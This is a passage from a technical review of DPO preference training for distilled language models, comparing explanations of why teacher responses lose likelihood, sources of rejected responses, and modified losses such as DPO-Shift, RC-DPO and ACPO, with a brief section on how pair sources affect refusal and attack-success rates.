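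Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. For the filtered runs, they removed half the pairs based on their CHES scores.

| Training | Refusals, training requests | Refusals, test requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with final-layer SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO on filtered pairs with final-layer SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

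Plain DPO reduced refusals on the training requests by 3.5 points here, compared with 25.7 in the original experiment. The new runs used a learning rate of one millionth, a fifth of the original. Razin and colleagues had picked the largest learning rate at which training remained stable, which may have made the harm unusually severe. The test set has only 65 requests, so the drop from 72.3% to 70.8% is a single response. Combining both remedies produced ten more refusals than before training.

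### How the two explanations differ

Both explanations attribute the fall to the downward push on the rejected response. In both, the student's existing parameters determine which responses gain, and nothing in the loss makes those responses good ones. They disagree about which pairs are dangerous:

| Rejected response | Embedding similarity predicts | Squeezing predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the teacher's, and likely under the student | A large fall | A small fall, or none |
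| Unlike the teacher's, and unlikely under the student | A small fall, or a rise | A large fall |

The refusal experiment fits the similarity explanation better. The models wrote both responses themselves, so the rejected ones should have been fairly likely, yet the harm was severe. The pairs from other models should have caused more squeezing, but the chosen responses became more likely. (The learning rate for those pairs was also five times lower, which makes the comparison less clean.)

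The two explanations also differ on which responses gain probability. Squeezing favours whichever response is already most probable, so it can't explain why the probability Llama-3-8B gave to "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. The unembeddings of the other forms of "yes" provide an explanation for that fall. Squeezing is the simpler explanation for Ren and Sutherland's results, in which even unrelated sentences lost probability while the model's top predictions gained it.

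Both mechanisms could operate in the same run, at different positions or on different pairs. Luo and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since removing similar pairs and limiting the growth of the top predictions worked better together than either alone.

If the teacher responses are fixed, the two explanations favor different sources of rejected responses. Rejected responses from the student should cause less squeezing, but once the student has been trained to imitate the teacher, they may be too similar to the teacher's. Responses from a much weaker model are easier to tell apart from the teacher's but less likely under the student. The squeezing explanation therefore predicts that they do more damage, though some experiments with unlikely rejected responses conflict with that prediction.

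## Choosing the rejected responses

The trainer usually has the teacher's responses before the preference stage begins, but still has to choose a rejected response to pair with each one. The two explanations of displacement have conflicting implications for this choice. One implies avoiding rejected responses that resemble the teacher's, while the other implies avoiding those to which the student assigns low probability. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the choice directly in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* by changing only the source of the rejected responses in training.

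### The options and their costs

Rejected responses can come from the student, before or after the imitation stage, or from a smaller model. They can also be the teacher's failed attempts, which Tiwari and colleagues use, or copies of the chosen response with a small edit that makes them wrong.

The table shows Cai and colleagues' compute estimates for a student with 14 billion parameters. Each estimate is the size of the model that writes the responses multiplied by the number of tokens it reads and writes. The last column shows the typical probability per token that the student assigns to these responses after imitation, calculated from their average log-probability.

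| Source of the rejected responses | Estimated compute | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| The student before imitation | 100% | 0.80 |
| The student after imitation | 91% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4% | 0.68 |

For a 72B student, using the 0.5B model cuts the estimate by a factor of 108. Running time falls by less. Generating eight responses to each of 24,248 prompts took 2.37 GPU-hours with the 14B model, 0.64 with the 3B model and 1.22 with the 0.5B model, which tends to write longer answers. But the estimate counts only the responses used in training. A strong model often needs several attempts before it gets a problem wrong, so the estimate for a strong model is probably too low.

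The teacher's failed attempts cost nothing extra if the trainer has saved them, and an edited copy costs almost nothing.

Given these probabilities, squeezing should be weakest when the rejected responses are sampled from the student after imitation, and strongest when they come from the 0.5B model. Gradient entanglement should be strongest when the rejected response is an edited copy of the chosen one, because the two share nearly all their tokens.

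Cai and colleagues use a small example to show another weakness of near-copies. The task is to return the largest number in a list, and the chosen program returns `max(xs)`. One wrong program returns `min(xs)`. Another returns `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only if every number is negative. They give each program two features. The first is 1 if the program picks the maximum and −1 if it picks the minimum, and the second is 1 if it adds the unnecessary zero. Subtracting the rejected program's features from the chosen one's gives

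$$(1,0)-(-1,0)=(2,0),\qquad (1,0)-(1,1)=(0,-1).$$

A DPO step moves the student in the direction of this difference. The pair with `min(xs)` therefore trains it to pick the maximum, while the pair with the near-copy just trains it to leave out the zero, which is useful only if the student tends to add one.

### A smaller model's errors or the student's own

The students were Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. For the main experiment, Cai and colleagues used KoDCode, a collection of synthetic programming problems with unit tests. They first trained each student to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 problems. The preference stage used 24,248 other problems, with GPT-4o solutions that passed all their tests as the chosen responses. Each rejected response failed at least one test.

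For each student, the prompts, chosen responses, starting point and training settings stayed the same. The control kept training by imitation on the same chosen responses. The next table shows the percentage of correct programs on 5,000 held-out problems, averaged over four random samples per problem.

| Training after imitation | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
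| Continued imitation | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| DPO, student's own responses after imitation | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| DPO, student's own responses before imitation | 54.6 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| DPO, least helpful smaller model | 57.4 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| DPO, most helpful smaller model | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

The 14B student improved most when the rejected responses came from the 3B model. All 18 combinations of a student and a smaller Qwen model beat continued imitation and both versions of the student's own responses. For the 7B and 14B students, using their own responses as the rejected ones made the score worse than it was before the preference stage.

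The advantage is much smaller when the student always picks its most probable next token instead of sampling at random. Generating answers this way, the 14B student scored 63.3% when the rejected responses were its own from after imitation and 64.3% when they were the 3B model's, compared with 62.5% for continued imitation. Training against its own responses therefore seems to have made its random samples less reliable without much reducing how many problems it could solve. All four students showed a gap between the two ways of generating answers, of 2.7 to 5.9 points with their own responses from after imitation and 0.7 to 2.8 points with a smaller model's.

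Squeezing may be part of the reason. Lowering the probability of a smaller model's responses, which the student is less likely to produce, should concentrate probability on the student's most likely tokens. Lowering the probability of the student's own, more likely responses should instead spread probability out. This is a guess, because Cai and colleagues did not measure how concentrated the students' predictions were.

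On four other programming benchmarks, using the most helpful smaller model's responses as the rejected ones again beat using the student's own at every size, by 1.5 to 3.3 points on average. But the choice of smaller model mattered more here. Three of the 18 combinations did worse than continued imitation, and two did worse than using the student's own responses from before imitation.

The mathematics experiment used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. The 14B student scored 83.2% on MATH-500 with the 3B model's responses as the rejected ones, compared with 81.3% with its own responses from before imitation and 82.1% for continued imitation. The 72B student had little room to improve. It scored 91.8% with its own responses and slightly lower with those of three of the four smaller Qwen models. Results on AIME, a harder competition with few problems, were erratic. The 7B student scored 22.9% with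 a 1.5B model's rejected responses and 11.7% with a 3B model's.

The smaller model can come from a different model family than the student. Using rejected responses from small Llama models gave better results than using the student's own in all nine programming comparisons and in eight of nine on MATH-500.

These findings conflict with SODA, in which DPO helped even though the rejected responses came from the untrained student. SODA tested open-ended conversation and did not filter the student's responses for errors. Cai and colleagues kept only wrong answers, which may be unusually close to correct ones when a capable student writes them.

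### Mixing the sources

Cai and colleagues analyse the choice with their simplified model of distillation, in which training adjusts the weights on a list of features $\phi(x,y)$. Let $\hat u$ be the direction in which a small change to the weights improves the student's average score the fastest. Let $\bar\phi_0(x)$ be the average features of the rejected responses currently in use. The value of replacing them with response $y$ is then

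$$k(x,y)=\big\langle \hat u,\;\bar\phi_0(x)-\phi(x,y)\big\rangle.$$

If $k$ is positive, the replacement makes the first training step more useful. Suppose a source's responses have values of 3, 1 and −1. Their average, which the paper calls net transfer and writes as $\kappa$, is 1. One-fifth of the total movement (3 + 1 + 1 = 5) goes in the wrong direction.

They prove that switching to the new source improves the score by at least

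$$K\kappa-E,$$

where $K$ grows in proportion to the total amount of training and $E$ with its square. A positive $\kappa$ therefore guarantees an improvement only if training is short enough. Nobody can observe $\hat u$ directly, so the theory cannot rank sources in advance, but it does suggest experiments. For example, the net transfer of a mixture is the weighted average of its sources' net transfers, so scores should rise as the share of the better source grows.

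To test this, they used a smaller model's responses as the rejected responses for a random subset of the 14B student's prompts. For the remaining prompts, they used responses the student itself had generated before imitation training.

| Share from the smaller model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.7 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 62.1 | 62.6 |

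The score rose at every step in both series, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the sources. Replacing the first quarter of the responses brought 52% of the total gain with Llama and 42% with Qwen, compared with the 25% that an even increase would give. A trainer who already has the student's responses could therefore get much of the benefit by replacing only some of them.

### What the smaller model's responses contribute

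A rejected response might help because it contains a specific mistake on a specific problem. To test this, Cai and colleagues moved each rejected response to a different problem, renamed its main function to fit, and kept it only if it failed the new problem's tests. In a second version, they also shuffled its tokens, which kept the program's vocabulary but broke the code. In a third, they replaced each rejected response with meaningless text of the same length. The table shows each student's programming scores when the rejected responses came from a smaller source that was helpful for that student.

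| Rejected response | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (continued imitation) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Meaningless text | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Shuffled code from another problem | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Code from another problem | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Code for the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

For the three larger students, using meaningless text as the rejected response was barely better than continued imitation. Code from another problem recovered between half and nearly three-quarters of the advantage that matching code has over meaningless text, and all of it for the 7B student. Much of what the student learns is therefore not specific to the mistake in the matching code. The student may be learning to avoid general habits of weaker programmers, but shuffled code also helped, so some of the benefit must come from the words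 alone, regardless of their order.

The first three students did better when the rejected responses were meaningless text than when they were the students' own wrong answers. The 14B student scored 58.2% with responses it had generated after imitation training and 60.9% with meaningless text. Making the students' own wrong answers less likely must somehow have hurt their performance.

### Likelihood under the student

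Cai and colleagues suggest that a useful rejected response should look like a real answer to the task but be relatively unlikely under the student after imitation. Across sources of rejected responses, higher likelihood went with lower programming scores, with correlations of −0.97 for the 7B student, −0.87 for 14B, −0.75 for 32B and −0.84 for 72B. Each correlation is based on only five to eight sources, and removing a single source could weaken the 32B correlation to −0.41. The sources also differ in size, response length and the kinds of errors they make, so likelihood may not be the cause.

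A more controlled experiment varied likelihood within each source. Each model wrote eight responses per prompt, and the researchers selected from these in three ways for the 14B student: one favoured unlikely responses, one favoured likely responses and one was random. They kept a prompt only if all three selected programs ran to completion, passed the same fraction of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens.

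| Source | Unlikely | Random | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.3 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| 1.5B | 63.1 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| 3B | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| 7B | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| 14B (student before imitation) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.5 |

Unlikely rejected responses led to higher scores than likely ones for every source, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. This is good evidence that likelihood has some effect, but it doesn't explain the larger gap between the student's own responses and those of smaller models. The unlikely selection from the 14B model and the random selection from the 3B model had the same average log-probability per token, −0.363, but led to scores of 59.9% and 62.9%, respectively.

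The strength of the downward push doesn't explain the gap either. Cai and colleagues averaged the gradients of the rejected responses over 128 prompts, using only the final layer and correcting for length. The average was almost the same size for the 7B model's responses as for those the 14B student wrote before imitation, but training with the 7B model's responses gave a score two points higher. The average was smallest for the responses the student wrote after imitation, as expected for text close to the student's own samples.

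### What happened to the teacher's responses

Cai and colleagues also tracked a fixed set of 512 pairs for the 14B student, and the rejected response became less likely in every pair. The table gives the average change in the chosen response's log-probability over the preference stage. A chosen response counts as preserved if its log-probability did not fall. "Newly failed" problems are those the student solved before the preference stage but not afterwards.

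| Source of rejected responses | Change in chosen log-probability | Chosen responses preserved | Newly failed problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student after imitation | −6.8 | 5.3% | 288 | 58.2 |
| Student before imitation | −8.2 | 9.6% | 299 | 59.6 |
| 0.5B | −6.7 | 11.7% | 262 | 62.5 |
| 1.5B | −10.9 | 7.8% | 324 | 62.0 |
| 3B | −10.2 | 12.5% | 247 | 62.6 |
| 7B | −8.8 | 12.3% | 215 | 61.6 |

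Displacement occurred with every source, and around nine in ten of the teacher's responses became less likely. Students trained with smaller models' responses as the rejected ones still improved. The 3B model's responses led to one of the largest average falls in likelihood and the highest score, while the student's own responses, generated after imitation, led to one of the smallest falls and the lowest score. Across the sources, the correlation between the average change in likelihood and the gain in accuracy was 0.02.

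The share of chosen responses preserved was more informative. When it was higher, the student tended to fail fewer problems it had previously solved, with a correlation of −0.72. But this could easily be chance, because the correlation is based on just six or seven sources (the paper gives both numbers) and the researchers checked 18 such relationships.

RC-DPO is meant to preserve more of the chosen responses. It changes the loss by rescaling the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses to balance their effects.

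| Source of rejected responses | Loss | Change in chosen log-probability | Chosen responses preserved | Score without random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student after imitation | DPO | −6.8 | 5.3% | 63.3 |
| Student after imitation | RC-DPO | −11.7 | 1.0% | 62.2 |
| Student before imitation | DPO | −8.2 | 9.6% | 62.0 |
| Student before imitation | RC-DPO | −5.7 | 12.9% | 62.5 |
| 3B | DPO | −10.2 | 12.5% | 64.3 |
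| 3B | RC-DPO | −5.9 | 18.6% | 64.3 |

When the rejected responses came from the 3B model, RC-DPO nearly halved the average fall, but the score did not change. The score on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, was 0.3 points lower. When the rejected responses came from the student after imitation, RC-DPO made the fall larger. In this experiment, the source of the rejected responses mattered more for accuracy than how well the loss kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

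### The warnings about unlikely responses

The squeezing account predicts that pushing down unlikely responses does more damage, yet Cai and colleagues got better scores when the rejected responses were unlikely. Their probability measurements only partly fit the account. The probability of the chosen responses fell further when the rejected responses came from the 3B model than when they came from the student itself, but it fell least with the 0.5B model's responses, which were the least likely.

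The results may conflict because the rejected responses differed in how unlikely they were. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes the harm to rejected responses whose probability is already extremely low, where lowering it further teaches the model little, and treats many other rejected responses as informative. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm magnifies changes at low probabilities, so the rejected response can dominate the update. For example, lowering a probability from 0.02 to 0.01 changes its logarithm by 0.69, whereas raising one from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by only 0.02.

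Most of the smaller models' responses were probably outside this range. The 0.5B model's responses had a typical probability of 0.68 per token, and selecting for unlikely ones lowered this only to about 0.50, though some individual tokens must have been much less likely. Meaningless text should be far less likely still, yet using it as the rejected responses didn't lower the scores below those of continued imitation. The gap between the implicit rewards may have widened so quickly that the training signal faded before it could do harm. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* argues that the signal often fades too little to prevent squeezing, at least in vision-language models.

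The best choice of rejected responses could also depend on how much the model is trained. Ren notes that squeezing gets stronger late in DPO, because by then training has made the rejected responses very unlikely, whatever their probability was at the start. Cai and colleagues made one pass through their data, about 95 updates, with a low learning rate, while Ren and Sutherland's experiments ran for up to eight passes. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that early in DPO, the upward push on chosen responses moves the model towards its final state while the downward push on rejected ones works against it, and that this later reverses.

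Tiwari and colleagues appear to contradict Cai and colleagues more directly. They select the most likely incorrect response and report a gain of 1.7 points over random pairs, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Tiwari and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that the selection changed | Chosen and rejected | Rejected only |
| Model used to measure likelihood | Teacher | Student after imitation |
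| Student before DPO | No imitation stage | Imitation of 75,752 responses |
| Student size | 1.2B to 4B | 14B |
| Learning rate and passes | $5\times10^{-6}$, two passes | $5\times10^{-7}$, one pass |

The most important difference is that Tiwari and colleagues changed both the chosen and rejected responses at once. Their gain could come entirely from improving the chosen responses, since selecting by likelihood also helped when they used imitation alone. Selecting by likelihood also tends to remove rambling text. In one programming example, random selection picked a correct solution followed by thousands of tokens of unrelated Android code, while the likelihood rule picked a clean solution of 114 tokens. Cai and colleagues avoided most such differences by matching the rejected programs on length and test results.

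Whether the student has first been through an imitation stage could also matter. Without one, a small student may assign very low probability to even ordinary responses, and a learning rate ten times higher makes a collapse easier. Choosing rejected responses that the student is likely to produce might be sensible in that case but unnecessary after thorough imitation. To test this, researchers would have to train a student of one or two billion parameters with and without imitation, varying only the rejected responses in each case. Cai and colleagues' smallest student has 7 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the smallest students. There are also fewer models smaller than those students to supply rejected responses.

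### Safety training with a stronger model's responses

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared sources of preference pairs for safety training. They used six students of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each student first went through supervised training that included safety data, then DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts.

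In the safety test, each student responded to 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. A rating of 5, the most harmful, counted as a successful attack. The table shows averages over the six students.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | Student's own | 57% |
| Larger open model's | Student's own | 55% |
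| GPT-4o's | Student's own | 54% |
| Best of six models of similar size | Worst of the six | 28% |
| Original pair labelled by people | Original pair labelled by people | 26% |
| Best of all 11 models | Worst of the 11 | 22% |
| Student's best | Student's worst | 14% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the fourth, sixth and last rows. The usual distillation pair, which has a strong model's response as chosen and the student's as rejected, was among the least safe options. In a separate comparison with general-purpose prompts, the source of the pairs changed average scores on five standard benchmarks by at most two points, so those benchmarks would not have shown the problem.

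Wang and colleagues think that the students learned a shortcut. When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the chosen and rejected responses apart almost perfectly. A student could therefore reduce the loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning when to refuse. But Wang and colleagues could not identify the shortcut. In tests with human-preferred responses as the chosen ones, the attack rate went from 51% to 49% when they matched the lengths of the two responses, to 60% when they removed formatting artefacts, and to 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt.

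Ease of separation can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's programs are probably also easy to tell from a 0.5B model's, yet pairing them improved Cai and colleagues' students. The two kinds of safety pairs also differ in more than their source. When both responses came from the student, a reward model checked which was better, but when one came from GPT-4o, nobody checked that the student's was worse. If both responses in such a pair were refusals, DPO would make the student's own way of refusing less likely, which is how Razin and colleagues' students came to refuse less often.

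The results also depend on how the researchers count attacks. By a simpler, keyword-based measure, pairs from all 11 models gave the lowest average rate, 36%, compared with 54% for pairs from the student alone. Wang and colleagues compare the sources only with one another, not with the student before DPO, so it is unclear whether the pairs with GPT-4o made the students less safe or just failed to make them safer.

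Both groups got poor results when they paired a strong model's response with the student's own. Cai and colleagues replaced the rejected response with a smaller model's, while Wang and colleagues replaced the chosen response with a better one from the student. Cai and colleagues did not measure safety, so anyone who uses their method would still need to test whether the student refuses harmful requests.

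## Changing the loss to protect the teacher's response

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, choosing rejected responses well improved the student, but most of the teacher's responses still became less likely. Preventing this requires changing the loss. The new loss can add a reward for the chosen response, penalize the rejected one less, or replace the goal of an ever-larger margin between the two with some other target. Most of these changes result in a smaller margin.

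### Adding a reward for the chosen response

The simplest remedy adds the imitation loss to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to raising the chosen response's log-probability. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination DPO+NLL, for negative log-likelihood, and traces it to a 2024 paper on iterative training for reasoning.

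The added term gives different losses to two students that have the same DPO loss. In the example where both had a DPO loss of 0.313, one student had raised the log-probability of the teacher's response from −100 to −95, and the other had lowered it to −110. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the total loss is 5.06 for the first student and 5.81 for the second. The reference model's total is 5.69, so lowering the log-probability to −110 now increases the loss.

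Many implementations average the imitation term over tokens instead of summing it. For a 200-token response, a weight of 10 on the average is equivalent to a weight of 0.05 on the sum, so a value of $\lambda$ means little unless the reader knows whether the term is averaged or summed.

DPO-Positive, or DPOP, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response has fallen below its reference probability. As Pang and colleagues restate it, the loss on a pair is

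$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)-\beta\lambda\max\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}\Big)\Big).$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 1, the student that raised the teacher's response keeps its loss of 0.313. For the student that lowered it by 10, the penalty is 1, which cancels the gap and returns the loss to 0.693. When the teacher's response is less likely than under the reference model, the penalty multiplies the upward push on it by $1+\lambda$. When it is more likely, DPOP is the same as DPO, whereas the imitation term still lowers the loss as the response's probability increases.

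The penalty doesn't guarantee that the chosen response stays at its reference level, because it is inside the same logistic function as the gap. If the chosen response falls by 10 and the rejected one by 30, the loss is 0.313 again. A larger $\lambda$ only increases the penalty for a fall.

Both additions can keep the probability of the teacher's response from falling, as they did in Yuan and colleagues' TL;DR runs. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely prevented the fall in a length-normalised version of DPO, but it has no matching run without the term, so the probability might not have fallen even without it. Even with the term, training made the model somewhat worse at certain tasks.

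*C2-DPO* (Asadi et al., 2026) takes a related approach, limiting how much probability can move between the two responses and the rest of the distribution. It reports improvements over DPO for several models.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes a different method that is also called DPOP. It adds a third response to each pair, which the reference model generates by always choosing its most probable next token. The loss lowers the probability of this response, but only while the student still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. This targets the text that squeezing would make more likely. After thorough training to imitate the teacher, though, that text may be close to what the teacher would write, and making it less likely could do harm.

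### Weakening the push on the rejected response

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

Yang and colleagues either fix $f$ or change it steadily during training. The factor reduces the rejected response's weight in each update, so the ratio $d_+/d_-$ rises from 1 to $1/f$. If both log-probabilities fall by $s$, DPO's loss stays the same, but DPO-Shift's loss increases because its gap shrinks by $\beta(1-f)s$. With $f$ at 0.9, the student that made the teacher's response more likely has a loss of 0.327, and the one that made it less likely has a loss of 0.371.

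To compare the updates, take again the pair whose gradients have squared lengths of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5. At the first step, with $\beta$ at 0.1, an imitation term with $\lambda$ at 0.05 exactly doubles the push on the chosen response. The changes are then

$$\delta_+\approx C(2\times1-1.5)=0.5C,\qquad \delta_-\approx C(2\times1.5-4)=-C.$$

For DPO-Shift, they are $C(1-1.5f)$ and $C(1.5-4f)$.

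| Update | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-0.5C$ | $-2.5C$ | $+2C$ |
| DPO with imitation term, $\lambda=0.05$ | $+0.5C$ | $-C$ | $+1.5C$ |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | $-0.43C$ | $-2.3C$ | $+1.88C$ |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | $+0.25C$ | $-0.5C$ | $+0.75C$ |

The DPO step and the step with the imitation term move the parameters the same distance, so making the chosen response more likely instead of less likely gives up a quarter of the margin. DPO-Shift with $f$ at 0.5 moves the parameters in the same direction as the step with the imitation term, but half as far. With $f$ at 0.95, the chosen response still becomes less likely. For this pair, $f$ has to be below two-thirds to prevent that.

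The two remedies behave differently later in training. As the gap between the implicit rewards widens, both pushes in DPO-Shift weaken together, but the imitation term keeps its full strength. If the gradients in the example stayed the same, then with the imitation term the rejected response would start to become more likely once the gap passed about 0.85, and the gap would stop growing at about 1.95. An imitation term therefore limits how far the student can separate the two responses, and a larger $\lambda$ lowers the limit.

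### Choosing the weights from the gradients

A single value of $f$ treats every pair alike, although the ratio that a pair needs depends on its gradients. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length:

$$\eta\left(\frac{g_+}{\|g_+\|}-\frac{g_-}{\|g_-\|}\right)$$

Writing $c$ for the cosine of the angle between the gradients, a small step of this kind changes the log-probabilities by

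$$\delta_+\approx\eta\,\|g_+\|(1-c),\qquad \delta_-\approx-\eta\,\|g_-\|(1-c).$$

Since a cosine is at most 1, a small step on a single pair never makes the chosen response less likely or the rejected one more likely. Other pairs in a batch can still make the chosen response less likely. In the example, the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the chosen one's, so normalising gives the same direction as $f=0.5$. Normalising requires the trainer to compute the two gradients separately.

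*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also changes the weights during training. At step $t$, its method, RC-DPO, multiplies the chosen response's gradient by $\alpha_t$ and divides the rejected response's gradient by $\alpha_t$, which makes the ratio $d_+/d_-$ equal to $\alpha_t^2$. When $\alpha_t^2$ is 2, the chosen response in the example rises by $0.35C$ and the margin grows by $1.06C$. For a given student, the loss has the same value as in DPO, so the loss curve alone doesn't reveal the difference. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, RC-DPO reduced the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood with some sources of rejected responses and increased it with another.

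Other methods choose weights for individual tokens. Yuan and colleagues' sparse variant keeps only a few tokens of each response in the margin, so that words common to both responses drop out. *GAW-PO* (2026) leaves the chosen response alone and gives each token of the rejected one a weight $w_t$:

$$\beta\sum_t w_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^-\mid x,y_{<t}^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^-\mid x,y_{<t}^-)}$$

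This weighted sum replaces the rejected response's implicit reward. A token gets a small weight if lowering its probability would interfere with the preferred behaviour, and no token is pushed down more strongly than in DPO. Suppose a teacher's proof and the student's wrong proof share twenty lines and differ in one. DPO pushes down every token of the wrong proof, while suitable token weights would concentrate the push on the faulty line. Weighting tokens separately fits the cause of the fall in Yuan and colleagues' sentiment experiment more closely than applying a single factor to the whole response.

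Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, avoid computing a gradient of the preference loss for pairs whose two responses are most similar. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the parameters, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. It still uses an ordinary preference loss for pairs whose responses differ clearly. Each check tests for the result the trainer wants but yields only one bit of information, so the method needs many checks.

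### What DPO-Shift achieves in training

Yang and colleagues prove that one step of DPO-Shift leaves the chosen response more likely than one step of DPO would, by an amount proportional to

$$(1-f)\,\langle g_+,g_-\rangle,$$

averaged over the data. The comparison is with DPO and not with the student before the step, so the chosen response can still lose probability, as it does in the example with $f$ at 0.95. The result is also exact only at the first step. Afterwards the two losses see different gaps and therefore scale the whole update differently.

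The experiments trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, each after an imitation stage, for one pass through UltraFeedback. On held-out pairs, a smaller $f$ gave higher chosen log-probabilities but ranked fewer pairs correctly by implicit reward. Ranking accuracy barely changed at 0.9 and 0.95. Even 0.99 visibly raised the chosen log-probabilities, although it hardly changes the direction of a single step. This may be because the modified loss penalizes a shared fall in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, while DPO has nothing to stop such a fall from building up over many steps.

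The evidence that the answers improved is much weaker. These are the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.75$ | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
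| DPO-Shift, $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Seven of the 16 settings beat DPO with Llama, and three did with Qwen. Picking the best of 16 would produce some gain by chance. The low scores at 0.5 are more informative, because that setting protects the chosen response most and loses much of what the preference stage had added.

Yang and colleagues support their case with two further measurements that partly repeat the first. Perplexity on the held-out chosen responses, the inverse of the typical probability per token, was 4.5 for DPO-Shift with $f$ at 0.95 and 19.0 for DPO, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.05. The difference is large, but perplexity is another measure of the chosen responses' probability. In a head-to-head comparison, a Llama model preferred DPO-Shift's answers when $f$ was close to 1. This judge saw the dataset's chosen response and was told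 to reward closeness to it as well as quality, which favored answers that imitated it.

Values of $f$ above 1 can make training fail. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B with $f$ at 1.05, it soon produced unreadable text, even though the theorem implies that such a value would raise both the chosen probability and the margin for pairs whose gradients point in opposite directions. This may be because, with $f$ above 1, a shared fall in the two probabilities widens the gap in the formula, so the student can reduce its loss by making both responses less and less likely.

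### Weakening the push only after the gap is wide enough

ACPO is a relative of DPO-Shift that calculates the factor during training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, developed it for models that take images as well as text. They set a target gap $\tau$ of 0.1 for each token in the two responses together, and multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-\tau}{\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)},$$

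which they keep between 0.3 and 0.95 and treat as a constant when computing the gradient. Before the pair reaches its target, the push on the rejected response is almost as strong as in DPO. Suppose the target is 20 and the implicit rewards have reached +5 and −20. The gap of 25 exceeds the target, and $\hat\alpha$ falls to 0.75.

Huang and colleagues trained the 14- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3 on about 320,000 preference pairs of several kinds, some of which involved distillation. For image descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the student wrote the rejected ones, often without seeing the whole image or with part of the answer already given. The chosen responses' implicit reward rose at first and later declined to about +2 with DPO, but stayed near +10 with ACPO. The final gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards was about 27 for DPO and 30 for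 ACPO, so protecting the chosen responses did not reduce the margin in this run.

The DPO run did not show displacement, since the chosen responses' implicit reward stayed positive. ACPO prevented the loss of an earlier gain.

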